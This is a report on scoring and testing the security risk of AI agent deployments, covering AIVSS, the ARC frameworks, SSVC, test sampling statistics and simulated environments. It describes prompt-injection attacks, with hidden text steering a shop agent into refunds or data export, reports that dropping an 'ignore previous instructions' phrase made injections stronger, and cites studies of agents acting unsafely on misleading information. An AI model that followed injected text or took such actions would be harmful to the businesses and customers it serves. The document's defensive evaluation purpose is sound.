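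Several AIVSS factors measure properties that almost any language model has. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The flaw's CVSS score is only 2.1 and the assistant scores 0 for tools, but language, context, opacity and other factors bring the factor sum to 6.5 and the AIVSS score to 7.1, which is rated High.

### What the official examples leave out

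OWASP works through ten examples, one for each of its main categories of agent risk, and sets Attack Requirements to None in all of them. Yet two of the examples involve conditions that few agents meet. In one, the agent still holds administrator credentials from an earlier session, and in the other, it can use a company's internal code-generation tools.

The assumed-configuration rule in CVSS could justify rating Attack Requirements as None, but OWASP doesn't explain this choice, though it explains many of its others. The choice could affect the score in six of the examples. In the other four, Attack Complexity is High, so a different Attack Requirements rating could not have lowered the score.

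A dispute over Attack Requirements affects an AIVSS score less as the factor sum rises. The two nginx flaws scored 7.3 and 8.5 under CVSS. They would score 7.8 and 8.8 with a factor sum of 2, like set-up A's, and 9.4 and 9.7 with a sum of 8, like set-up C's. Serious and moderate flaws therefore end up with similar scores in a powerful agent.

The ten examples show the same compression. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven of the ten rated Critical. None of the agents has a factor sum below 6.5, so the examples don't show an operator how much tight restrictions would lower an agent's score.

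OWASP also leaves unclear whose features the assessor should score. It asks the assessor to assess the system but describes the uplift as specific to each flaw. In its example of a criminal who uses a faked identity to extort money from a chief executive, most of the factors describe the attacker's agent. The victim's company could not lower that score by changing its own settings.

### Problems in the formula

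OWASP's scoring counts an agent's downstream reach twice. It tells assessors to judge the damage to subsequent systems by everything the agent can reach through its tools, which raises the CVSS score. The tools factor then measures the breadth and power of those same tools. In the official tool-misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development systems is the reason for both the High rating for damage to subsequent systems and the maximum scores for tools, identity and multi-agent interaction.

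The double counting makes little difference in that example, because the CVSS score is already 9.4 and leaves only 0.6 to add. The flaw would score 9.4 with no agent features and 10.0, after rounding, with all ten at their maximum, and both scores are Critical. This narrow range is a serious limitation for the shop, because the vendor assumed set-up C when scoring the hidden-text flaw, and that Base score is already near the top of the scale. If the shop put it into AIVSS, the result would hardly differ between A and C.

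The AIVSS formula has the opposite problem at the bottom of the scale. A flaw can have a CVSS score of 0, for example when a product never calls a library's faulty function. Taken literally, the formula would raise that score to 7.8 in set-up C, because the whole scale is then available for the uplift. An assessor should leave such a flaw unscored.

The mitigation factor causes a larger distortion because it multiplies the whole total, including the CVSS score that OWASP calls the "baseline risk floor", so the final score can fall below that floor. The tool-misuse example has a CVSS score of 9.4 and scores 9.9 with weak safeguards. Partial safeguards would lower the score to 8.2, and strong safeguards would lower it to 6.6 (9.92 × 0.67).

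If an assessor rates the safeguards as strong, the score is multiplied by 0.67. The maximum score of 10 then becomes 6.7, so no flaw can score above Medium. This rating can affect the score more than all ten factors combined, and the assessor may be the person who wants to release the agent.

A single safeguard can also lower the score several times. In set-up A, the agent scores 0 on autonomy because an employee approves its replies. The assessor might also count that employee as a strong mitigation, lowering the score from 6.6 to 4.4. If the shop had already adjusted the CVSS score to show that a person must act, the same employee would lower the score three times. The assessor can avoid this by listing each safeguard once, next to the value it changes.

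Applying the mitigation factor to the uplift alone would keep the floor, but safeguards would then barely change the score of a flaw at 9.4. A more useful fix would be to require separate evidence for each effect of a safeguard, such as the share of doctored drafts that the employee stops.

### OWASP's own caveats

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. They rank flaws, but the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. Users should not average scores, and should treat two scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equal.

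This is sensible advice, but it makes the band boundaries very important. OWASP still regards the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful because the two scores fall in different bands. In set-up C, half a point on one factor was enough to cross a boundary. An assessor whose score is near a boundary should say which single change would move it across.

The value of 0.67 for strong mitigation is provisional. OWASP chose it by agreement among the designers and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their safeguards work. OWASP also says that AIVSS and CVSS scores are not directly comparable, although both use the same bands and 10-point scale. A company that sets its patching deadlines by CVSS score would need separate deadlines for AIVSS scores.

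Scores from different versions of AIVSS are not comparable either. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used version 0.5 to assess a protocol that lets agents make payments. That version averaged the CVSS score with the factor sum, so a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 scored 6.3, or 6.7 in a design with several interacting agents. With the same factor sums and default multipliers, version 0.8 would give 9.3 and 9.4. In the newer version, a low factor sum no longer lowers a serious flaw's score, but the difference between the two designs shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1.

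### Schemes that rate the whole deployment

AIVSS only scores flaws. The owner of set-up C may have no known flaw and still want to know whether an agent with uncapped refunds and an export tool is acceptable. Two schemes address that question. Both are abbreviated ARC, so anyone reporting an "ARC rating" should specify which scheme they used.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. In the framework, a "capability" is an action that the agent can carry out with its tools, so set-ups B and C have a capability for business transactions and set-up A does not. An organisation keeps a register of risks, each tied to a capability, a component such as the model, or the design of the system. It selects the risks that apply to its agent and scores each on the five-point scales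 for impact and likelihood. Risks that reach a minimum score on both scales need controls.

The main worked example is a hypothetical agent that searches the web and writes research reports. The company set its minimum scores at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Injection through malicious websites scored 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, because others had demonstrated such attacks and the attacks required no access to the company's systems. Excessive permissions scored 1 on both, because the agent could reach nothing restricted. Of 38 applicable risks, 10 met the minimum, and these led to 17 controls.

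A second hypothetical agent, which writes and deploys simple web applications, had 48 applicable risks. Its owner set a lower minimum likelihood, and 25 of the risks passed. The difference between the two agents therefore partly reflects how cautious their owners were.

The framework's main strength is that it puts a written reason beside each score, so a reviewer can disagree with a particular claim about the deployment. The published example also shows why someone should check the paperwork. The main text names ten risks, but only three of them count as relevant in the paper's scoring table. Two of the others have numbers that do not appear in the paper's risk register, so the authors may have renumbered the risks without updating the example.

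The threshold can leave rare disasters without controls. Suppose the shop's owner gives the loss of all customer records an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3. Under the research agent's threshold, that risk would need no controls. An owner who uses this framework should add a rule that risks with the highest impact scores need a control, whatever their likelihood.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, take a stricter approach. Their scheme scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

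- autonomy, the scope of its decisions, and how far one action feeds into the next;
- what it may do, how many systems it can reach, and how many people a failure could affect;
- its memory, whether its actions are reversible, and its control over other agents;
- the sensitivity of its data, the harm from combining data, and the routes by which data can leave.

An agent is in the High tier if it scores 3 on any dimension, or if it is fully autonomous and a person only watches. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that many harmless features could not cancel out one dangerous one. In their example, an assistant only advises people but handles regulated data. Its average score is 1.42, but it is rated High risk because its data scores 3.

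The scheme also calculates an average, which is supposed to separate Low from Medium but cannot affect the tier. An agent is Low only if every dimension scores 1, and a single 2 makes it at least Medium. An average of 1.5 already requires at least one score above 1. The tier is therefore the highest score on any dimension, adjusted for autonomy.

Under this rule, the shop's set-ups B and C are both High whatever the refund cap, because both agents send requests to an outside payment service and reaching a third-party system scores 3. Set-up A would be Medium if customers' addresses count as confidential data. If they count as regulated data, A would also be High, and all three set-ups would be in the same tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may seem too restrictive, but argue that early warnings help developers build safeguards in time. That is a reasonable defence of a screening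 tool, but it doesn't help an owner decide whether a refund cap is worth having.

The example scores also show how easily assessors can depart from a rubric. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as able to execute payments, and their rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Yet they give their example transaction agent a 1, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. The agent is therefore rated Medium, but a 3 would have made it High.

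### SSVC: a decision tree in place of a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision about when to act, not a score. The assessor answers a few questions, called decision points, each with a short list of possible answers. The organisation decides in advance which action follows from each combination of answers.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, has drafted a version for use with AIVSS. Its possible outcomes are Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-Cycle (sooner than the next regular update) and Immediate. One decision point is whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Another, in CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, is how much autonomy the agent has and how much it influences its surroundings.

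An invented tree for the shop could look like this:

| Agent's impact level | No known exploit | Public demonstration | Attacks under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, as in set-up A | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle |
| Medium, as in set-up B | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate |
| High, as in set-up C | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate | Immediate |

CERT/CC recommends assessing the impact level for the whole system rather than for each flaw, and repeating the assessment periodically and after significant changes. This avoids the confusion in AIVSS over whether the factors describe the agent or the flaw. When the shop adds the export plugin, it updates one answer, which puts every open flaw in the correct row.

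A decision tree can also keep information that the CVSS formula discards. CERT/CC's *Attack Requirements* presents the CVSS metric of that name as a decision point, so a tree can branch on it. The shop could then treat a flaw that needs an optional plugin differently from one that affects every installation.

The drawback is that somebody has to fill in the table, and its entries are judgements, just as the weights in a formula are. SSVC lets two shops choose different actions for the same flaw because their losses and resources differ. This makes it less useful to a vendor that wants to publish one rating for all its customers. OWASP intends SSVC to be used with AIVSS, turning AIVSS severity bands into decisions. Errors in an AIVSS score could then carry over into the tree, so the shop should base its answers on the inventory where it can.

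### Unknown settings and evidence from real incidents

The inventory for set-up C did not record whether the harness keeps notes between emails. The schemes give the assessor different ways to handle such a gap. No scheme's ratings have yet been shown to match real harm.

| Scheme | What happens to an unknown setting | Check against real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| AIVSS | The assessor must still choose 0, 0.5 or 1 | OWASP plans to study incidents |
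| Agentic Risk and Capability Framework | The assessor must still choose scores for impact and likelihood | Incidents and studies support the listed risks, but not the scores |
| TrustX ARC | The scheme drops dimensions that do not apply, but has no value for "unknown" | Illustrative scores only |
| SSVC for agents | The assessor can follow each possible branch | Still a draft |

For the flaw with a CVSS score of 5.8, set-up C scores 8.9 under AIVSS if the agent has no memory, 9.1 if it remembers only the current conversation and 9.3 if it keeps notes. Without knowing which applies, an assessor can't tell whether the flaw is High or Critical. OWASP's standard file format has no value for "unknown", so a guess looks the same as a known value unless the assessor adds a note. It is better to publish the range and say that the agent's memory is unknown.

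An unknown setting is more dangerous in TrustX ARC if the assessor treats it as not applicable, because the scheme then drops that dimension. If the dimension should have scored 3, a High-risk agent can appear to be Medium. With a decision tree, the shop can check whether all the possible answers lead to the same action and, if they do, act without waiting for the vendor to reply.

OWASP presents a December 2025 survey of contributors as an outside check on AIVSS. The contributors ranked the ten risk categories by severity and put manipulation of an agent's goals in the top three, but it has the lowest score of the ten in the AIVSS worked examples. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since each example covers one scenario and the survey asked about whole categories. Even close agreement would not have shown that high scores predict serious incidents, because the survey collected opinions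 from people connected with the project.

Liu and colleagues used published attacks on coding assistants to list extra risk factors for such agents, but these factors do not affect the tier. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* leaves testing its risks and controls to future work. A proper test of any of these schemes would score deployments from their settings before any incident, include similar deployments that had no incident, and compare the scores with the losses.

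## Choosing which configurations to test

A company that uses one agent can test the set-up it runs. The agent's vendor has a harder problem, because its customers have connected the same product to different tools with different limits. Suppose the vendor has 20,000 customers, of whom 40% run something like set-up A, 57% something like B and 3% something like C. If it can run only a hundred tests, it has to choose which deployments to copy.

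To choose well, the company needs a sampling frame, the list from which testers draw their sample. Ideally, the frame has one row per deployment and records the tools, permissions and limits from its inventory. Testers can't draw a deployment that is missing from the frame, however many tests they run.

### Vendors' own records

Whoever runs the harness usually has the best records. Anthropic, for example, can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. It found that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 previous sessions. A sampling frame made up mostly of new customers would overstate how often a person checks the agent's actions.

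Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds data from June 2026 on permission settings. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, while 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The figures differ partly because the first counts sessions and the second counts users. Counting sessions is reasonable for predicting how many attacks will succeed, but a company choosing which deployments to test should count each customer once.

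Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which Anthropic regards as practically the same as allowing any command. A list of configurations that records only "approval required" would miss these exceptions.

Such data soon go out of date. On 14 August, Anthropic began replacing the prompts by default with an automatic check in new sessions on several of its plans. A frame built from the June figures would describe settings that many users no longer have, so every frame needs a date.

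Even an accurate record of an approval setting doesn't show how well people use it. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% stopped it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so a frame should record how many prompts a reviewer sees as well as whether approval is on. The testers were not working on their own code and may have been less careful than usual. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests work badly but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks.

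A vendor's records also cover only its own product. The refund cap is set in the payment company's control panel, so the vendor of the shop's agent has to ask its customers about it.

### Scans of the internet

Outsiders can count the agents and plugin servers that respond on the public internet. In early 2026, three security companies did this for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant designed to run on its owner's machine. Censys searched for the title of the agent's control page and found 21,639 instances on 31 January, according to its *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

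The counts differ partly because the scans ran on different dates, and Censys saw the number grow from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. The counts also depend on the unit, because one address can host several instances. None of these scans can detect an agent that is reachable only from its owner's machine or is behind a protective tunnel. OpenClaw's default settings and documentation favour those arrangements, so scans over-represent owners who ignored the advice. Even so, most of the instances Censys found prompted visitors for an access token.

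Scans of MCP servers, which offer tools to agents, have a similar bias. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidates from two search engines for internet-connected systems. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and confirmed 7,973 live servers, of which 40.55% offered their tools without requiring a login. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database, with names, phone numbers and addresses. The 40.55% is therefore weak evidence of how many businesses leave real data open.

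No single source covered the whole population, so Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, combined eleven sources in July 2026 and confirmed 640 servers. Of the 414 that Padilla tested, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way to grant access to an account. Servers without OAuth may still restrict access. In the larger scan, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, but 29% of all servers required a key or fixed token instead. In Padilla's study, 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one run had disappeared by the next, three days later, so testers who sample from a scan should draw their sample immediately.

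### Files, downloads and surveys

Public configuration files are easy to collect, but they are not independent. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 of them from 10,008 code repositories. About 10% were exact copies of a file in an unrelated repository, and three-quarters of the matching pairs crossed organisations. If ten organisations copy one faulty template, testing all ten copies shows how common the fault is but reveals only one fault. Fewer than 1% of the files declared permission limits. Madatha treats that figure as indicative only, because the program that read the files was unreliable and found just 31 true cases.

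A file may also contain rules that no software enforces. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study that found security-related content in 14.8% of 2,303 instruction files for coding agents. An instruction never to issue large refunds would count as security-related content, but it does not enforce a refund cap. The frame should have separate columns for written rules and enforced limits.

Downloads give a rough idea of which tools people use. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 public tools for the UK AI Security Institute and inferred use from downloads of 3,854 MCP servers. By this measure, tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads don't show whether an agent ever called the tools, and the data exclude tools that companies build for themselves and never publish.

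In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents and focused on 86 systems in pilot or production use. In 68% of these, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 40% mainly served outside customers, as the shop's agent does. They recruited many respondents through conferences, an online course and professional networks, and they warn against reading the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. People who volunteer for such a survey may well run more tightly controlled systems than the owners a scan finds.

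The company selling the shop's agent has an advantage over all these researchers because it has a customer list. It can get the agent's settings from its own records and send customers a short questionnaire about refund caps and export rights. Customers who don't reply should form their own group, because spreading them over A, B and C in proportion to the replies would assume that they are as careful as the customers who answered.

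### Random draws

The simplest way to choose from the frame is at random. Every deployment then has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the share among all customers. The weakness is that rare set-ups are easy to miss. If a share *s* of deployments runs set-up C, the chance that *n* draws include none of them is

(1 − *s*)^*n*

If set-up C makes up 3% of deployments, a random sample of 50 has a 22% chance of missing it (0.97^50 = 0.22). The company needs to draw 99 deployments for a 95% chance of including set-up C at least once, and one example is too few to estimate how often it fails. To expect 20 examples, the company would have to draw about 670 deployments.

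### Extra tests for dangerous groups

In stratified sampling, testers divide the frame into strata, which are groups of similar configurations, and draw from each one separately. They can then test a dangerous stratum more heavily and correct for this afterwards. If stratum *h* contains a share *W_h* of all deployments, and a share *p̂_h* of its *n_h* tests fail, the estimate for all deployments and its variance are

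*p̂* = Σ *W_h* *p̂_h*

Var(*p̂*) = Σ *W_h*² *p_h*(1 − *p_h*) / *n_h*

Here *p_h* is the stratum's true failure rate, which testers replace with *p̂_h* in practice. The formula assumes that each test uses a separately drawn deployment and that the sample is a small part of the stratum.

Suppose a test counts as a failure when hidden text from a stranger causes money or customer data to leave the shop. The failure rates in this table are invented.

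| | Set-up A | Set-up B | Set-up C | Standard error, all deployments | Standard error, C alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of customers | 40% | 57% | 3% | | |
| True failure rate | 2% | 10% | 60% | | |
| 100 tests in proportion | 40 | 57 | 3 | 2.6 points | 28 points |
| 100 tests with extra for C | 30 | 40 | 30 | 2.9 points | 9 points |

The true rate for all deployments is 8.3%. Moving 27 tests to set-up C makes the estimate of that rate slightly less precise but the estimate for C three times as precise. This is worthwhile for a company worried about losing customer records. The allocation that gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate would put only about six of the hundred tests in C.

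Testers have to apply the weights when they report the result. If they pooled the hundred tests, including the extra ones for C, without weighting them, the expected failure rate would be 22.6%, nearly three times the true rate. The weights are accurate only if the frame is. If 6% of customers run C rather than 3%, and the difference comes from B's share, the true rate is 9.8%. More tests would not reveal that error. These weights are based on the number of deployments, and weighting by loss is a separate step in producing a rating.

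### Covering combinations of settings

Sampling from a frame finds combinations that customers already have. A vendor may also want to find harmful combinations before any customer tries them. Ten on/off settings give 2^10 = 1,024 configurations, but six tests are enough to cover every combination of values for any two settings (both on, both off, and each on without the other).

| Test | Settings that are on |
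|---|---|
| 1 | All ten |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 2, 5, 8, 9 |
| 5 | 3, 6, 8, 10 |
| 6 | 4, 7, 9, 10 |

The design works because, among tests 2 to 6, each setting is on in a different pair, and those five tests form exactly ten pairs. Six tests can cover at most ten settings, by a 1973 theorem that *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011) attributes to Katona and to Kleitman and Spencer. A design with only five tests can cover at most four settings.

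The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends combinatorial testing for ordinary software. In one example from its *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a program has to run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, protocol, processor and database, and ten tests cover every pair of options. For ten on/off settings, 13 tests cover every combination of values for any three settings.

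Testing every pair of values catches most software failures, but not all. In a NASA database application, 67% of failures depended on the value of a single factor, 93% on two or fewer, and 98% on three or fewer. Some failures in other systems NIST studied involved four to six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore advises covering combinations of four to six factors, but doesn't promise that this will find every defect. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* reports that no failure involving more than six has turned up.

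Testing every pair of settings is often not enough for agents, because an attack may need several permissions and a missing safeguard. Suppose setting 1 is the export function, setting 10 lets the agent send email by itself, and setting 5 is a filter that removes hidden text. Stealing the customer list requires export and automatic sending to be on and the filter to be off. Export and automatic sending are both on only in test 1, where the filter is also on, so all six tests could pass even though the theft is possible. Any three settings have eight on/off patterns, so six tests must miss at least two of them.

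An agent may also fail in only some runs of the same configuration. If a configuration fails in 5% of runs, testers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail. At 59 runs each, the 13 tests that cover every combination of three settings take 767 runs. Testers must also replace impossible combinations, such as an uncapped refund in a shop with no refund tool, while still covering the other pairs in those tests.

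A vendor that has already tested some configurations can work out which combinations it has missed. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues describe ways to measure the share of combinations that an existing set of tests covers. For example, an agent might have four yes/no settings: whether it sends email itself, has a refund tool, has no refund cap, and can export records. Set-ups A, B and C cover 16 of the 23 pairs of values that can occur. One of the missing pairs is a refund cap with the export function. A cautious shop could easily end up with that pair if it capped refunds and forgot about the export plugin.

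### Searching for the worst configuration

A tester who wants to find the reasonable worst case can start by attacking the most permissive plausible configuration, then remove one permission at a time to find out which ones the harm depends on. Starting from a safe configuration and adding permissions one by one is more likely to miss the harm, because an export function, for example, may look harmless until the agent can also send email.

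When a tester searches many configurations for the worst one, the result tends to overstate how often that configuration fails. Suppose 20 configurations all fail in 10% of runs, and a tester runs each one ten times. There is a 77% chance that at least one fails three or more times, which would make its failure rate look at least three times as high as it is. The tester should run the apparent worst case again and report only the new results.

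| Method | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | The failure rate across all deployments | Misses rare set-ups |
| Stratified draws with extra tests for dangerous groups | A rate for each group and a weighted overall rate | Depends on knowing each group's share |
| Combinatorial coverage | Harmful interactions between settings | Gives no failure rate for real deployments |
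| Search for the worst configuration | The reasonable worst case | Finding nothing may mean only that the search was poor |

With only a hundred tests, the company selling the shop's agent could use most of them for a stratified sample and save the rest for a search.

### What zero failures prove

Suppose none of *n* independent runs fails. As in a dangerous-capability evaluation, the upper limit *p* on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, is then

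*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate is probably below 3%, but after 30 clean runs in set-up C, it could still be as high as about 10%. For very small samples, testers should use the exact formula, which gives an upper limit of 63% after three clean runs.

Testers also need this limit for a stratum with no failures because, if they put *p̂_h* = 0 into the variance formula, that stratum contributes no uncertainty, however few tests they ran.

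The runs also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one attack are not. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tried each of 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times against each of three Claude models with the automatic check on. None of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded. If all 720 were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.4%. If the ten repeats of a scenario always turned out the same way, there would be only 72 independent results, and the limit would be 4.2%.

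The truth is probably somewhere between. Statisticians estimate the effective number of runs as

*n* / (1 + (*r* − 1)*ρ*)

where *r* is the number of repeats and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With *r* = 10 and a correlation of 0.5, the 720 attempts are worth about 131, and the limit is 2.3%. Clean results give no way to estimate *ρ*, so a careful report gives both ends of the range.

The limit also doesn't cover other kinds of attack or other configurations. The attackers had tuned their scenarios against an older Claude model, and an attacker who tuned them against the current one might do better. The test also gives little evidence of how much the automatic check helps, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it, which amounts to less than one success in 720 attempts.

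### Variation between configurations and between runs

Results can vary because configurations differ, or because the same configuration behaves differently from one run to the next. If testers draw *m* configurations at random and run each one *r* times, the variance of the average failure rate is

*σ_b*²/*m* + *σ_w*²/(*mr*)

where *σ_b*² is the variance between the configurations' true rates and *σ_w*² is the average variance between runs of one configuration. More repeats shrink only the second term. With the invented rates for A, B and C, 100 configurations run once each give a standard error of 2.8 points, while ten configurations run ten times each give 4.1 points.

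To estimate an overall rate, testing more configurations is better than repeating each one, unless new configurations take a lot of work to build. But without repeats, nobody can tell whether a harmless result means that a particular configuration is safe or was just luck. The individual results in AGENTS4D have this weakness because Zhou and colleagues ran each case only once per pairing.

### Searching the possible runs of one configuration

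Repeatedly running an agent is an inefficient way to find rare failures, because most runs show its usual behaviour. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching through the runs that a configuration could produce. Its framework, BOA, keeps the configuration fixed. The tester specifies the model, how it picks each token, the prompt, the environment with its tools, a judge that labels runs as unsafe, and a limit on how unlikely a run may be.

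That limit is a number *ε* between 0 and 1. BOA counts a run only if its probability is at least *ε* times the probability of a typical run of the same length. It then calculates a safety score:

*S* = total probability of the counted runs judged safe / total probability of all counted runs

Suppose the shop's agent has three possible responses to the hidden text, all equally long. It ignores the text 90% of the time, asks an employee 8% of the time and pays the refund 2% of the time. Many safety tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. Such a test would find only the first response, which is safe. Ten random runs would miss the refund 82% of the time. A complete search would give a score of 0.98 if *ε* is small enough, but the score means little without the value of *ε*. At *ε* = 0.05, the cut-off is about 4%, so BOA would exclude the refund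 and report a perfect 1.0.

A model has far too many possible responses to list, so BOA builds a tree. It extends the model's output four tokens at a time, keeps up to ten alternatives at each step, and estimates how safe each branch is by letting the model continue from it. The search starts broadly, then concentrates on the branches most likely to turn out unsafe. When the model completes a tool call, the environment carries it out, and a new tree starts from the result.

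Lin and colleagues tested four open-weight models from 2024 on 72 prompts from an existing safety benchmark. On the prompts where all four models had been judged safe under greedy decoding, the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.88, so BOA found unsafe runs that the standard test had missed. The best average across all prompts was 0.53, but this does not predict results in ordinary use, because Lin and colleagues deliberately included many prompts on which the models disagreed. Their description of how they selected the prompts adds up to 48, not 72.

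The researchers then tried seven prompt-injection attacks. Removing the phrase that told the model to ignore all previous instructions made the attacks stronger against every model. For Qwen2.5 14B, the score fell from 0.42 to 0.09. A vendor that tests only with obvious injections could therefore overestimate its agent's safety. The smallest model scored 0.40 without a defence, 0.83 when explicitly told to distrust outside instructions, and 0.33 when given a more general safety reminder.

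An important gap in the evidence for BOA is that Lin and colleagues did not report whether 20 random runs would have found the same failures. They compared BOA with one greedy run per prompt, although for most of the models BOA generated about as much text as 10 to 20 ordinary runs. They also describe the score in their experiments as the fraction of explored runs that the judge labelled safe. If they did not weight that fraction by probability, the scores are too low, because the search is directed toward unsafe branches.

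The search took between 122 and 358 seconds per prompt on Nvidia H100 processors, with a limit of 600 seconds. For Qwen2.5 32B, at 139 seconds per prompt, running 72 prompts on one configuration would take about 2.8 hours. Six configurations would take about 17 hours, and all 1,024 would take about 119 days. The search also needs the model's probabilities for each next token, which a shop renting a closed model may not be able to get.

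## Building test environments that behave like real ones

To test set-up C, the evaluator needs to give the agent a mailbox to read, orders to look up and a payment service that responds to its refund requests. Using the shop's own systems could cost money, so most tests use substitutes. If a substitute behaves differently from the real system, the failure rate in the test may not apply to the shop, even if the evaluator chose the set-up carefully.

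### Three ways to supply the downstream systems

The easiest way to replace real tools in a test is to have a language model imitate them. When the agent requests a refund, a second model writes the confirmation that the payment service might have sent. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2024, was an early system of this kind. Adding a tool takes little more than a description of it, so the evaluator can try many tools.

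But the imitating model works only from the information someone has given it. If nobody mentions the $50 cap, it may confirm a $500 refund in set-up B, and the test will overstate the damage that B allows. It may also generate a customer record that contradicts one it generated ten steps earlier.

A second method is to run a copy of the real software in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. The shop could install its order database on a separate machine, fill it with invented customers and connect the agent to a test account at the payment company. The cap then works as it does in the real shop, provided someone copied the setting. This method takes more work, and the copy goes out of date when the shop changes its systems.

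The third method is to test the agent on the live systems, with limits and close monitoring. This uses the real software, but any harm the agent causes is also real. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, that such a test could cause the leaks and damage it was meant to forecast. Having an employee approve every refund makes the test safer, but it also makes set-up C more like A. The evaluator should therefore record what the agent requested as well as what went through.

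| Method | Cost | Fidelity | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model imitates the tools | Low | Replies look plausible, but limits and records may be wrong | Little, if nothing real is connected |
| Sandboxed copy of the software | Time to build the copy and keep it up to date | Same code and limits, but invented data and no real customers | Low while the isolation holds |
| Live systems with limits and monitoring | Staff time on every run, plus any losses | Highest, although the monitoring changes the set-up | Real money, data and people |

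An evaluator can use all three in turn. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding uncertainty and tool failures to a simulator first, then moving selected scenarios to staging copies of real applications. The last step is a limited trial in real work, with a person approving any action that could have serious consequences. The shop could run a thousand emails against imitated tools, then rerun the failures on a sandboxed copy. It should also rerun some of the passes, because an unrealistic tool can hide a failure as well as cause one.

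### Scenarios that a language model writes

A test also needs scenarios for the agent to deal with, and writing them by hand is slow. For ForesightSafety-SAGE, people wrote seven scenarios for each of 16 kinds of failure. A language model then wrote 100 more for each kind, and filtering kept 60 of those, bringing the total to 1,072.

In one scenario, the agent reviews a building permit. According to a summary, the building has passed every inspection, but the source records show that it still needs a second fire inspection. Another model, playing a user in a hurry, urges the agent to rely on the summary. The agent looks at the records, ignores the discrepancy and closes the permit on the third turn. The simulated tool logs the change, so the judge can assess what the agent did as well as what it said.

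Across 12 models, 47.1% of runs were unsafe. The two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, were below 10%, and Llama 3.3 70B was above 80%. Jia and colleagues ran every scenario with two sets of instructions, one telling the agent that it was trusted to work independently and the other stressing its limits and the risks of its actions. The second set made most models safer, but it helped less when the agent relied on misleading information, as in the permit scenario. Those failures were also the most common, at 77.9% of runs. A stranger's false claim that a manager has approved a refund is a similar case, so sterner instructions are unlikely to solve the shop's problem.

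Jia and colleagues designed every scenario to provoke a failure, so the 47.1% is not a forecast for ordinary work. One model, GPT-5.4, expanded the scenarios, built the tools, played the attacker and acted as the main judge. Three other models usually agreed with its verdicts, so the labels are probably sound, but that agreement doesn't show that the scenarios resemble real work. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator cannot fully reproduce unreliable tools, the pressure to finish a task or the ambiguity of real settings.

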